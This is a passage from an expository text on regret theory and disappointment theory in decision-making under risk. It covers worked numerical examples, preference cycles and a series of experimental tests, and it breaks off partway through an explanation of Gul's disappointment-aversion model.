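| B | 12 | 12 | 0 |

The expected utilities are the same in both tables, 4.39 for A and 4.38 for B, so someone who maximises expected utility very slightly prefers A in both. For regret theory we need the differences within each column. A payoff of 20 has a utility of 10.99 and a payoff of 12 has a utility of 7.30. With separate tickets, the sum for A is

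0.4 × φ(10.99) − 0.6 × φ(7.30) ≈ 2.7

so the person chooses A. With overlapping tickets, it is

0.4 × φ(3.69) − 0.2 × φ(7.30) ≈ −1.1

so the person chooses B. When the tickets are separate, someone who picks B and draws a low number misses out on the whole 20. When they overlap, B pays 12 on those tickets, which leaves much less to regret.

We can also measure the effect by adjusting A's prize until the person is indifferent between A and B. Expected utility theory predicts indifference at a prize of 19.9 in both tables. Regret theory predicts it at 16.8 with separate tickets and 22.1 with overlapping ones, a difference large enough for an experiment to detect.

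### The Allais pattern

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described choices that expected utility theory cannot explain. In one version, a person prefers a sure 3 to a 0.8 chance of 4, but also prefers a 0.2 chance of 4 to a 0.25 chance of 3. The second choice divides both probabilities in the first by four. This also divides both expected utilities by four, so the order of preference should stay the same.

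Regret theory predicts the switch if the two shrunken bets are independent, like tickets in two different lotteries. Consider the sure 3 to begin with. With probability 0.2 the risky bet fails, and the sure 3 is ahead by its full utility of 2.41. With probability 0.8 the risky bet succeeds, and the sure 3 is behind by only 0.62. The sum is

0.2 × φ(2.41) − 0.8 × φ(0.62) ≈ 0.35

so the person takes the sure 3. After the probabilities shrink, four things can happen:

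| Result | Probability | Contribution in favour of the 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bet on 3 wins | 0.20 | +0.747 |
| Only the bet on 4 wins | 0.15 | −0.792 |
| Both win | 0.05 | −0.025 |
| Neither wins | 0.60 | 0 |

The sum is about −0.07, so the person now takes the chance of 4. The choice changes because the bet on 4 can now win when the other bet pays nothing. This was impossible when the 3 was certain, but with independent bets it happens 15% of the time, and the regret of missing the 4 is then large.

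The switch disappears if both shrunken bets use the same 100 tickets, with one paying 3 on tickets 1–25 and the other paying 4 on tickets 1–20. The bet that pays 4 is then ahead on 20 tickets and the bet that pays 3 is ahead on five. Each probability is a quarter of what it was in the original choice, so the sum is a quarter of 0.35 and the person still chooses the 3. Herweg and Müller stress that regret theory attributes Allais's patterns to how the outcomes of the two options are paired, not to the size of the probabilities. Theories that value each option on its own, such as Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, predict the same choice for either arrangement of the tickets, so experimenters can tell the theories apart by comparing choices under the two arrangements.

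### A preference cycle

Regret theory can also make preferences run in a circle. Han Bleichrodt, another economist who spoke at Sugden's 2015 session, illustrated this with three options:

| | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Likely win | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Sure thing | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The utilities of 18, 8 and 4 are 10.10, 5.28 and 3.03. Each row of the next table compares two of the options, and each number is a probability multiplied by φ of the difference in utility:

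| Comparison | Tickets 1–30 | Tickets 31–60 | Tickets 61–100 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely win over long shot | −3.174 | +3.638 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Long shot over sure thing | +5.635 | −1.583 | −2.111 | 1.94 |
| Sure thing over likely win | −1.010 | −1.010 | +2.111 | 0.09 |

All three sums are positive, so the person prefers the likely win to the long shot, the long shot to the sure thing, and the sure thing to the likely win. With a linear φ, the three sums would add up to zero, so they could not all be positive.

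The cycle accounts for a puzzle called *preference reversal*, which psychologists reported in 1971. Many people choose a likely small win over an unlikely large one, yet name a higher price for the unlikely one. In the example, the person chooses the likely win, but would find a sure 3.94 as good as the likely win and a sure 5.06 as good as the unlikely one. Loomes and Sugden published this explanation in 1983.

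Cycles are not an accident of the exponents. Take three equally likely states and three options with the following utilities, where a and b are any positive numbers:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | a | a + b |
| Y | a | a + b | 0 |
| Z | a + b | 0 | a |

Swapping X for Y gains a in one state and b in another, and loses a + b in the remaining one. Swapping Y for Z has the same effect with the states in a different order, and so does swapping Z for X. A person who likes one of these swaps must therefore like all three, so their preferences form a cycle. If they dislike one, they dislike all three, and their preferences cycle in the opposite direction. Their preferences can be transitive only if they are indifferent to the swaps, which requires φ(a) + φ(b) = φ(a + b). For a continuous function, this holds for every a and b only if φ is linear. So a person who follows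 regret theory and has transitive preferences is maximising expected utility.

Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, prove a stronger result, which lets the person combine the regrets from different states in almost any way, not only by adding them. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, found a gap in the proof, where one proposition leaves out the assumption of *completeness*, meaning that the person can rank any two options. In one of their counterexamples, the person never finds any option at least as good as another. The main theorem does assume completeness, so such preferences don't contradict it.

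X, Y and Z also have identical distributions of utility, so the person has a strict preference between options that differ only in which state brings which result. With a = b = 1 and φ(d) = d^1.5, the person prefers X to Y, since 1 + 1 is less than 2^1.5 = 2.83. If we add 0.1 to each of Y's utilities, Y has a better distribution of utility than X, which economists call *first-order stochastic dominance*, but the person still prefers X. *Stochastic Dominance in Regret Theory* (Quiggin, 1990) shows that, in general, the theory requires such choices. However, the theory never leads anyone to choose an option that is worse in every state, because every term in the sum would be negative.

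### The general form

The original theory assumes that regret depends only on the difference between two utilities. In 1987 Loomes and Sugden dropped this assumption and replaced φ(u(x) − u(y)) with a function Ψ(x, y) of the two outcomes themselves:

sum over states s of p(s) × Ψ(A in s, B in s) > 0

This allows a person to react differently to two pairs of outcomes that have the same difference in utility. Symmetry becomes Ψ(x, y) = −Ψ(y, x). Regret aversion becomes Ψ(x, z) > Ψ(x, y) + Ψ(y, z) when x is better than y and y is better than z. If the two sides are always equal, Ψ(x, y) is a difference between two utilities and the theory reduces to expected utility.

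Fishburn reached nearly the same formula from the mathematical side. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* sets out his theory, which compares two probability distributions through a function that is *skew-symmetric* (swapping the distributions reverses its sign) and *bilinear* (linear in each distribution). Bilinearity means the person compares every outcome of one option with every outcome of the other and weights each pair by the product of the two probabilities. We did the same with the independent bets in the Allais example, so the two theories agree for independent options. Fishburn and LaValle (1987), in *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty*, later applied the function state by state, so that it also matters which outcomes occur together.

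Later work also derived regret theory from axioms about preferences, as Savage did for expected utility theory. *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* (Sugden, 1993) uses axioms similar to Savage's for choices between two options, but drops transitivity and strengthens some of the others.

The mathematics does not include emotion, and a psychological explanation based on attention leads to much the same formula. In *salience theory*, which Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer proposed in 2012, people pay too much attention to states in which the two outcomes differ strikingly. We can read φ(d) = d^1.5 as the difference d multiplied by an attention weight of √d. *Regret Theory and Salience Theory* first presented salience theory as a special case of the original regret theory, once regret aversion is relaxed. The revised version, *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience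 Theory for Decisions under Risk* (2019), instead presents the original regret theory as a special case of salience theory, which is in turn a special case of the general form. So choices that fit the formula are not in themselves evidence that people feel or foresee regret.

### When nobody learns what the other choice would have given

Feedback can separate the two explanations, because regret should depend on what people expect to find out. In the earlier example, regret subtracts 0.2 times the squared difference from a person's utility. Suppose that money is utility and that this person can take a sure 4 or toss a coin for 10 or nothing. If they toss and lose, they know they gave up 4, so their regret is 0.2 × 4² = 3.2. This happens half the time, so the toss is worth 5 − 1.6 = 3.4.

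The value of the sure 4 depends on whether someone tosses the coin anyway. If so, half the time the person sees that they could have had 10, and regret subtracts 0.2 × 6² = 7.2. This lowers the average value of the sure 4 to 4 − 3.6 = 0.4, so the person prefers to toss. If nobody tosses the coin, the person has no missed win to regret, so the sure 4 keeps its full value and the person takes it. The payoffs and probabilities are the same in both cases. The standard formula assumes that the person always learns the forgone outcome, so it covers only the first case.

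Bell's *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret* (1983) includes cases where nobody ever finds out what the rejected option would have produced. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, give the example of a gambler who loses at roulette after deciding against craps. The gambler probably regrets not having played craps at all, and compares the loss with the whole range of results craps might have brought, rather than with each roll of dice in a game they probably didn't watch. Regret of this kind need not lead to cycles. Bikhchandani and Segal find two families of transitive preferences based on it, which include preferences that differ from expected utility.

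In *Regret in Games*, Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin (2026) instead define regret by the gap between what people get and what they believe they would have got from another choice. Someone who takes the sure 4 and never sees the coin might then compare it with the toss's average of 5. The gap is 1, so the regret is 0.2 and the sure 4 is worth 3.8, still more than the toss.

Ignorance may not always reduce regret, though. *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (Sanchez, 2022) reports work by Daniel Feiler and Johannes Müller-Trede in which people could feel less regret when they saw the forgone alternative than when it remained uncertain. If so, leaving the coin unflipped could make the sure 4 less attractive, which would reverse the prediction.

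### Three or more options

The original theory covers only choices between two options. With three, there are two forgone outcomes in every state, and the theory does not specify how to combine them. One possibility is to compare an option with each of the others in turn and add up the sums. Another is to compare it only with the best outcome available in each state, apply φ to the shortfall, and choose the option with the lowest average. For two options, both rules give the same choices as the original theory. For the three options in the cycle, they disagree:

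| | Total over pairwise comparisons (higher is better) | Average regret against the best outcome (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | +1.48 | 5.75 |
| Likely win | +0.37 | 5.29 |
| Sure thing | −1.85 | 6.65 |

The pairwise rule picks the long shot, while the best-outcome rule picks the likely win. Experiments with pairs of options cannot show which rule is right, because both rules give the same answer when there are only two options.

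The pairwise rule has the drawback that irrelevant options can change the result. Suppose the choice also included three more long shots, each paying a penny less than 18, which nobody has a reason to choose. The likely win beats each of them by about 0.46, which raises its total to 1.76 and puts it ahead of the original long shot. Quiggin (1994), in *Regret Theory with General Choice Sets*, rules out this sort of manipulation and shows that doing so is enough to determine the form of the theory. The best-outcome rule is not open to it, since an option that is not the best in any state cannot affect anyone's regret.

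But even under the best-outcome rule, the preference between two options can depend on a third. If only the sure thing and the likely win are available, the person takes the sure thing by a margin of 0.09. If the long shot is available too, the person takes the likely win, because they would regret missing 18 more after taking the sure thing than after winning 8. Sugden's axioms for larger sets of options allow this dependence.

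This dependence also weakens the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences. Loomes and Sugden show in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* that, under their generalised theory, a person whose pairwise preferences form a cycle does not trade round it forever or end up bankrupt. In the example, someone who considers all three options together picks one under either rule and has no reason to exchange it. Whether it is rational to let regret affect the choice is a separate question.

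Regret may also lead people to want fewer options. Adding an option can raise the best outcome in a state but never lower it, so under the best-outcome rule the regret from any given choice either grows or stays the same. The likely win has an average regret of 5.29 when all three options are available, 2.11 when the only alternative is the sure thing, and zero when there is no alternative. In *Anticipating Regret*, Sarver (2008) uses this idea to build a theory of choice between menus in which a person who expects to regret their choice may prefer a shorter menu.

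## Experimental tests of regret theory

Economists first tested regret theory by looking for two effects that most rival theories rule out: choices that change when the same payoffs are assigned to different tickets, and preferences that form a cycle. They found both in early experiments.

### Early support

In 1988 Loomes asked people what prize would make one bet just as attractive as another. When he changed which outcomes occurred together without changing either bet's probabilities, the mean answer rose from £17.52 to £22.58. The illustrative regret function gave a shift of about the same size for the bets on 20 and 12, from 16.8 to 22.1.

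The evidence for cycles came from preference reversal. Many psychologists attributed this to people thinking differently when they name a price for a bet than when they choose between bets. Loomes, Chris Starmer and Sugden tested this explanation by replacing the prices with a choice against a sure sum, so that all three comparisons were choices, and still found cycles. *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo, 2015) puts the share of cycles at about 20% in the 1991 and 1998 experiments by members of this group. The cycle that regret theory predicts was also more common than its reverse, which seemed to rule out careless answers, since carelessness might be expected to produce both equally often.

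### Splitting an event in two

David Harless found in 1992 that the effect of rematching largely disappeared when the experimenter displayed the same bets in certain ways. Regret theory does not explain this, because its predictions depend only on what each option pays in each state of the world.

Starmer and Sugden found a likely reason in 1993. When experimenters rearrange the tickets, they usually also change the number of columns in the table. In the bets on 20 and 12, bet B pays 12 in one column when the winning tickets are separate, but in two columns when they overlap. People may give an outcome more weight when they see it twice, even if its total probability is the same. This *event-splitting effect* pushes people towards B, just as regret does.

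Starmer and Sugden used four problems to separate the two effects. The idea can be illustrated with four displays of the bets on 20 and 12:

| Display | A pays 20 on tickets | B pays 12 on tickets | Regret theory's sum for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1–40 | 41–100 | 2.7 |
| Separate, B split | 1–40 | 41–60 and 61–100 | 2.7 |
| Overlapping | 1–40 | 1–40 and 41–60 | −1.1 |
| Separate, A split | 1–20 and 21–40 | 41–100 | 2.7 |

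Going from the separate display to the overlapping one changes both the matching and the splitting, so either could cause a move towards B. Splitting B's column while keeping the tickets separate changes only the display. Regret theory predicts that this has no effect, while event-splitting predicts a move towards B, or towards A if A's column is split instead. To isolate regret, an experimenter has to compare the overlapping display with the separate one in which B's column is split. Both have the same three columns and show two wins for B, so only the matching differs.

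When Starmer and Sugden made comparisons of this kind, event-splitting accounted for most of what had looked like regret. In *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010) concluded that event-splitting could explain almost all of the earlier evidence for regret aversion.

Researchers separately disputed whether event-splitting also explains the cycles. In 1998, Starmer and Sugden tested several explanations, including event-splitting, and concluded that anticipated regret was the best one, although small changes in the display affected the cycles. The economist Humphrey argued in reply that event-splitting best explained this sensitivity to the display.

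The same problem arose two decades later in tests of salience theory, a theory related to regret theory but based on attention. Several experiments appeared to show that matching affects choices as salience theory predicts. But Zheng and Loewenfeld, in *Salience or event splitting*, point out that these experiments again changed the number of displayed states along with the matching. They showed one group the original displays and another group displays in which the number and probabilities of the states stayed fixed. For one of Allais's problems, the original displays reproduced the published pattern, but the controlled displays gave no consistent effect. The other problems paired bets with the same average and spread, one with a rare high payoff and one with a rare low payoff. For these problems, the published effect did not appear even with the original displays. Loewenfeld (2024), in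 *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making*, adds that two other teams also controlled for splitting. One found no effect of matching, and the other found a moderate effect in the opposite direction.

### Cycles from similarity and from mistakes

Cycles can also run the other way. Suppose that three bets, from riskiest to safest, pay 10 with probability 0.20, 8 with probability 0.25 and 6 with probability 0.30. Someone who treats neighbouring probabilities as practically equal will compare the prizes and choose 10 over 8, and 8 over 6. But the difference between 0.20 and 0.30 is large enough to notice, so the same person may choose 6 over 10. This is a *similarity cycle*. In regret theory's cycle, each of these preferences is reversed.

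Brett Day and Loomes showed in 2010 that the same people, in the same experiment, produce preference cycles both in the direction regret theory predicts and in the opposite direction. This is hard to reconcile with regret theory, because a person with a single convex regret function should not produce both. It suggests that how people compare options depends on the particular numbers involved, and that a cycle in the predicted direction is weak evidence of regret.

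An excess of cycles in the direction regret theory predicts may not be evidence of cyclic preferences, because careless mistakes can also produce it. Suppose that someone ranks the sure thing first, the likely win second and the long shot last, and makes a mistake in 15% of choices. If the only mistake is in the choice between the sure thing and the long shot, the answers form regret theory's cycle. This has a probability of 0.15 × 0.85² = 10.8%. The opposite cycle requires mistakes in both of the other choices and has a probability of 0.15² × 0.85 = 1.9%. If most people are cautious and share this ranking, an experimenter will see many more cycles in the predicted direction even if nobody's preferences are cyclic. People probably make fewer mistakes when comparing their favourite with their least favourite, which would narrow the gap.

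Michel Regenwetter and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the wider literature in 2011. Baillon and colleagues report that Regenwetter's team found flaws in the methods of the best-known studies of cyclic choice and judged the cycles to be within the range of statistical error.

### Measuring the regret function

In these experiments, researchers gave everyone the same bets and counted their choices. Another approach is to measure each person's regret function and check whether it is convex, as regret aversion requires. This is difficult because a choice depends on two unknown functions, the utility function u and the regret function φ, so a strong preference could be due to either.

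Bleichrodt and colleagues solved this with the *trade-off method*, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe had developed in 1996 to measure utility. It produces a series of money amounts that are equally far apart in utility, whatever the shape of φ. In one of the two measurements in the 2010 article, subjects first chose between these options:

- €20 with probability ⅓, otherwise €16
- x₁ with probability ⅓, otherwise €11

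The computer varied x₁ until it had closed in on the amount at which the subject switched from one option to the other. The mean was €34.60. At this point the two states balance, so under regret theory

⅓ × φ(u(34.6) − u(20)) = ⅔ × φ(u(16) − u(11))

The next question replaced the €20 with the subject's own x₁ and looked for a new amount x₂ with the same method. The mean was €47.80. The €16 and €11 were still there, so the right-hand side of the equation was the same as before:

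⅓ × φ(u(47.8) − u(34.6)) = ⅔ × φ(u(16) − u(11))

The two left-hand sides must therefore be equal. Since φ is strictly increasing, the step from €20 to €34.60 must add as much utility as the step from €34.60 to €47.80. Repeating the question gave further mean amounts of €62.10, €76.80 and €93.30. These steps were also nearly equal in money, so utility was close to linear on average.

With utility measured in steps, the researchers could turn to φ. They set φ at 1 for a difference of one step and offered a choice between these options, here with the mean amounts:

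- €76.80 with probability p, otherwise €20
- €62.10 with probability p, otherwise z

One option is a single step ahead with probability p. The other is ahead by the difference between z and €20 with probability 1 − p. When the subject is indifferent, p × 1 = (1 − p) × φ(u(z) − u(20)), so φ of that difference is p/(1 − p). If p is ¾, for example, φ is 3. For someone with a linear φ, z must then be three steps above €20. In the measurement above, 1.7 steps were enough on average, so a difference of 1.7 steps counted as much as three single steps. The full results were as follows:

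| p | φ | Steps needed if φ is linear | Steps needed, measurement with p = ⅓ in the utility questions | Steps needed, measurement with p = ½ in the utility questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| ⅖ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| ⅗ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.15 | 1.3 |
| ¾ | 3 | 3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

Large payoff differences affected choices disproportionately more than small ones, as they do when φ is convex. Each option always paid different amounts in the two states, so event-splitting could not have caused this pattern.

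### Two versions of the measurement

The published results look much better for regret theory than those in the working paper of the same name. In the working paper, *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007) tested 82 students in Rotterdam. They excluded 16 who were extremely averse to risk and ten who had chosen clearly inferior options. Among the remaining 56 students, 30 had a convex regret function, 12 a concave one and 14 one with a mixed shape.

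However, the median curve began concave. For differences of one to five steps, φ was 1, 1.53, 2.25, 3.18 and 4.33. After the second step, each increase was larger than the one before, which is a sign of convexity. But even at five steps φ was below 5, so for the median subject five one-step regrets outweighed a single five-step regret, which is the opposite of regret aversion. Only 15 of the 56 subjects gave a difference of two steps more than twice the weight of a difference of one.

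The answers also failed a consistency check. The researchers measured φ for a two-step difference again, using different options. They predicted a median indifference probability of 0.595 from the earlier answers, but the actual median was 0.740. They suggested that subjects had treated a guaranteed €610 in one of the options as a starting point and dreaded falling below it.

For the 2010 article, Bleichrodt and colleagues ran a new experiment with 55 students in Barcelona, lower stakes and a different procedure. In 2007 they had varied the probabilities to measure φ and built each answer on the previous one. Now they varied the amount z, because pilot sessions had shown that small errors in the probabilities could distort the results. They classified the curves by the area beneath them:

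| | Subjects analysed for regret | Convex | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 56 | 30 | 12 |
| 2010, measurement with p = ⅓ | 42 | 37 | 4 |
| 2010, measurement with p = ½ | 46 | 41 | 5 |

The 2007 classification used a different rule, which allowed for mixed shapes. The median exponent in 2010 was about 1.5 in both measurements, as in the illustrative φ(d) = d^1.5. The article mentions a pilot with the same stakes and number of subjects (56) as the 2007 experiment, but reports only its utility results. In 2007 the authors had suggested that the curve might start out concave because people feel no regret over small amounts. The 2010 results count against this, since the amounts were much smaller and the curve was convex throughout.

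The measurements of individual subjects were noisy. Although 34 subjects had convex curves in both measurements, their exponents in the two were almost uncorrelated. Convexity was statistically significant for only 10 subjects in one measurement and 19 in the other. The method therefore measures regret aversion fairly well for the group but poorly for a particular person.

A bigger problem is that prospect theory can explain the same curve without regret. In this theory, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. When p is ¾, the amount z arrives with probability ¼, and someone who overweights that probability will accept a smaller z, as a convex φ would also imply. When p is ¼, z arrives with probability ¾, which the same person underweights, so they ask for a larger z.

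To separate the two explanations, Bleichrodt and colleagues included a question with p = ½. Regret theory requires z to be exactly one step above €20, while prospect theory predicts a different amount unless people weight a probability of ½ at exactly ½. The answers did not differ significantly from one step, which favours regret theory. But they had first excluded seven subjects whose answers were too far from one step, and four more from one of the measurements. With everyone included, the results for that measurement depended on the statistical test. Even after the exclusions, the answers implied a weight of 0.47 under prospect theory, so close to ½ that a single question can hardly decide between the theories.

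### A test tailored to each person

If φ really is convex, a person's own answers can be used to build options over which their preferences should form a cycle. Baillon and colleagues did this in Rotterdam. They measured utility with the trade-off method, then gave each subject choices made from their own series of amounts. For a subject with amounts x₀ to x₅, one set of options was:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
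|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₄ | x₄ | x₂ |
| B | x₂ | x₅ | x₃ |
| C | x₃ | x₃ | x₄ |

Each state has probability ⅓. A is two steps ahead of B in state 1 and one step behind in each of the other two. With a convex φ, the large difference outweighs the two small ones, so the subject should choose A. B compares with C in the same way, and C with A, so the choices should form a cycle. Earlier tests could miss a cycle because the amounts didn't suit a particular person's utility function. In this test they did, to the extent that the measurements were accurate. Every option also had the same number of states, so event-splitting could not affect the choices.

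There were 14 such sets. The researchers excluded four of the 54 students because their repeated answers suggested confusion. Of the other 50, 35 had convex regret functions and 15 had concave ones, much as before. But cycles were rare. Between 6% and 20% of subjects cycled on any one set, and 28 of the 700 response patterns formed the predicted cycle while 45 formed the opposite one.

Mistakes alone could account for this many cycles. When subjects repeated some of these choices, they changed their answer 27% of the time. If every choice has the same probability e of being a mistake, a repeated answer changes with probability 2e(1 − e), and a person with a fixed ranking produces a cycle with probability e(1 − e), which is half as often. Mistakes would therefore produce cycles in 13.5% of cases, more than the 10.4% observed.

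Baillon and colleagues also simulated 120,000 people who followed regret theory but made errors. More than 25% of their response patterns formed cycles under every assumption about the errors, and about half did under the more realistic ones. So the experiment should have detected cycles if its subjects followed regret theory.

One result weakly favoured regret theory: among the subjects whose functions were most clearly curved, those with more convex functions produced slightly more of the predicted cycles, though none produced more than three. Across all subjects, convexity did not help to predict individual choices. Prospect theory did better. The researchers used the same measurements to estimate each person's utilities and probability weights, and the resulting difference in value between two options strongly predicted which one the person chose. In some sets, though, the majority choice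 clearly went against prospect theory. Baillon and colleagues allow that people may have used simpler rules of thumb in the test, because its options had three outcomes while those in the measurement had two.

### Identical bets, matched differently

The most direct recent test dispenses with measuring utility. Loewenfeld and his co-author Jiakun Zheng offered two bets with exactly the same three equally likely payoffs, in an arrangement like this:

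| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet R | 18 | 10 | 2 |
| Bet S | 2 | 18 | 10 |

Anyone who cares only about payoffs and probabilities is indifferent between R and S, so even a slight concern with how payoffs are matched across states should show up in the choices. R pays 16 more than S in one state, and S pays 8 more than R in each of two others. With φ(d) = d^1.5 and utility equal to money, R's advantage counts for 64 and S's two advantages together count for about 45, so regret theory predicts that people will choose R. Each payoff has its own column, which rules out event-splitting as an explanation.

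In several experiments, subjects tended to favour S, the bet that is ahead more often. A statistical analysis that grouped subjects by their pattern of choices attributed this tendency to a minority who consistently favoured S. The majority did not respond to the matching, and no group behaved as regret theory predicts. The study has since appeared as *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk* (2026).

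Loewenfeld and Zheng also tested whether people were comparing what the two bets would pay in the same state, or only comparing numbers in the same column. In one display, the numbers in a column belonged to different states. In another, only comparisons across columns could reveal a difference between the bets. Both kinds of comparison affected choices, and comparisons within a state had a slightly larger effect. Some people seem to consider what the other option would have paid, but large differences don't get the extra weight that regret aversion implies.

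A preference for S has at least two possible explanations. The regret function may be concave, so that two moderate differences outweigh a large one. Or people may ignore the size of the differences and pick whichever option is more likely to come out ahead. *Correlation sensitivity* (Loewenfeld and Zheng, 2024) describes a laboratory experiment designed to distinguish between these explanations.

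### Feedback and felt regret

After these tests, little evidence remains for a convex regret function that people apply state by state. But people may still feel regret and try to avoid it. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that change what people expect to find out, because theories based only on payoffs and probabilities predict no effect.

Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues ran such an experiment in 1996 and describe it in a review, *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000). Participants chose between a safe gamble and a risky one. Those who expected to learn the result of the safe gamble whatever they chose tended to take the safe one, which spared them from finding out what the risky one would have paid. Those who expected to learn the result of the risky gamble either way tended to take it. The example of the sure 4 and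 the coin toss shows the same pattern.

The review lists studies of lotteries, investments, negotiations and consumer choices in which anticipated regret influenced decisions, as well as some studies that found no influence. Somasundaram and Diecidue found that feedback affected attitudes to both risk and regret. Most of their subjects were regret-averse but did not show the attitudes to risk that the researchers had expected.

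Regret that people have already felt can also change what they do next. In a 1997 experiment by Zeelenberg and Jane Beattie, participants offered another player a share of a sum of money. If the other player refused, both would get nothing, but the other player was actually a computer program that accepted the offer. Some participants then learned that they could have offered 10 guilders less, and others that they could have offered only 2 less. Those who had overpaid by 10 reported more regret and made lower offers to the next player. The difference in offers disappeared once the researchers accounted for reported regret. This is consistent with regret lowering the offers, but participants who had overpaid by 10 also had more reason to think a low offer would succeed, and their regret ratings may partly reflect that knowledge.

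Evidence from brain injuries also links regret to choice. In 2004 Nathalie Camille and colleagues had people choose between simple gambles and rate how they felt about the results. Sometimes participants saw only what their own gamble paid, and sometimes they also saw what the other would have paid. Healthy participants felt worse about a result when the rejected gamble had done better, and over time they learned to make choices that avoided this regret. Patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, neither reported regret nor learned to avoid it. The study included few patients, and such injuries can affect other aspects of decision-making. The result also doesn't constrain the shape of φ. Baillon and colleagues cite the study as evidence that regret helps regulate choice, but argue that regret theory's formula may not describe this process correctly.

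Felt regret also depends on things the formula leaves out. In a study by Kahneman and Tversky, participants read about two stockbrokers who lost the same amount, one by making a trade and the other by deciding not to. Nearly everyone thought the one who had traded would regret it more. Zeelenberg and colleagues found that people attribute more regret to someone who chose a bad outcome than to someone who received it at random, but more disappointment to the one who received it at random.

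People also compare outcomes in this way when someone else made the choice. In an experiment by Loewenfeld, one participant, the agent, chose between two bets on behalf of another, the principal, who received the payoff. The principal saw the choice and the result, then decided whether to give the agent a bonus. If 0.5 were added to each payoff of bet R above, R would plainly be the better bet, but S would still pay more in two of the three states. When choosing for themselves, principals nearly always took the better bet. Yet they tended to reward agents whose bet had turned out to pay more than the other, even though they knew that chance had decided the result. Many principals were therefore more likely to pay a bonus for the worse bet. Most either based the bonus entirely on which bet had paid more or ignored the outcome entirely, and those who did worse on a test of cognitive reflection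 were more likely to base it on the outcome.

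## Disappointment theory and its tests

Regret requires two options, the one a person took and the one they turned down, but disappointment requires only one. Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) points out that $10,000 may please a lottery winner much more if it is the top prize than if it is the lowest. A 1988 chapter of the same title describes a $5,000 bonus that delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. Within each example the money is the same and nobody has rejected anything, so the difference must come from what the person expected. Disappointment is the reaction to an outcome that falls short of expectations, and *elation* is the reaction to one that exceeds them.

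### One gamble, both feelings

The two feelings often occur together, because a bad result tends to be worse than expected and also worse than what the other option paid. Zeelenberg and colleagues constructed a choice that separates them. Five states of the world are equally likely, and someone chooses A₁ over A₂:

| State | A₁ pays | A₂ pays | A₁ compared with A₂ | A₁ compared with its own mean of $100 |
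|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $250 | $0 | +250 | +150 |
| 2 | $100 | $250 | −150 | 0 |
| 3 | $100 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | $0 | $100 | −100 | −100 |
| 5 | $50 | $50 | 0 | −50 |

In state 2 the person receives exactly the average payoff of A₁, but A₂ would have paid $150 more, so they feel regret but not disappointment. In state 5 they receive $50 less than the average, but A₂ would have paid the same amount, so they feel disappointment but not regret.

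The last column is based on the assumption that people expect the mean. Zeelenberg and colleagues allow that someone who receives $100 in state 2 may instead think of the $250 that A₁ would have paid in state 1, and so be disappointed after all. Theories of disappointment differ mainly in the reference point they use.

### Three formulas

Bell's model is the simplest. It treats money as utility and takes the mean as the reference point. Every unit above the mean adds a bonus e for elation, and every unit below it subtracts a penalty d for disappointment. Suppose a gamble pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise. The better outcome is (1 − p)(x − y) above the mean, and the worse one is p(x − y) below it. Multiplying each gap by its probability gives p(1 − p)(x − y) both times, so the gamble is worth

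px + (1 − p)y + (e − d) × p(1 − p)(x − y)

Every gamble is worth its mean when elation and disappointment are equally strong, because they cancel, and less than its mean when disappointment is stronger.

Loomes and Sugden (1986), in *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, start from expected utility instead of average money. Each outcome has its ordinary utility u, to which they add a second term, D, that depends on how far u lies above or below the gamble's expected utility:

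value = sum over outcomes of p × [u + D(u − expected utility)]

D is symmetric, so D(−g) = −D(g), and convex for positive gaps. A result that exceeds expectations by 4 therefore brings more than twice the elation of one that exceeds them by 2, and the same holds for disappointment. If D were linear, the added terms would cancel, as they do in Bell's model when e equals d, and the theory would reduce to expected utility. The regret function φ plays a similar role in regret theory but applies to a difference between two options.

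In the third model, which Gul (1991) proposed in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, the reference point is the value of the gamble itself. An outcome is disappointing if the person would rather have the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the sure amount that they find exactly as good as the gamble. Disappointing outcomes receive extra weight, and the size of this weight depends on a single parameter, β:

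value = [sum of p × u over elating outcomes + (1 + β) × sum of p × u over disappointing outcomes] / [1 + β × probability of disappointment]

A person with a positive β is averse to disappointment, and β = 0 gives expected utility.

Under this definition, a gamble's value depends on which outcomes are disappointing, which in turn depends on the value. With two outcomes, the worse one is always disappointing. With more, one can try each way of dividing the outcomes until one is consistent. Suppose a gamble pays 4 with probability 0.4, 2 with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.3, and β is 0.5. If 2 counts as disappointing, the gamble is worth 2.5/1.3 = 1.92, which is a contradiction because 2 is more than that. If 2 counts as elating, the value is 2.2/1.15 = 1.91, which is consistent. A person who receives 2 is therefore slightly elated according to Gul, but disappointed according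 to Bell or Loomes and Sugden, because 2 is below the mean of 2.2.

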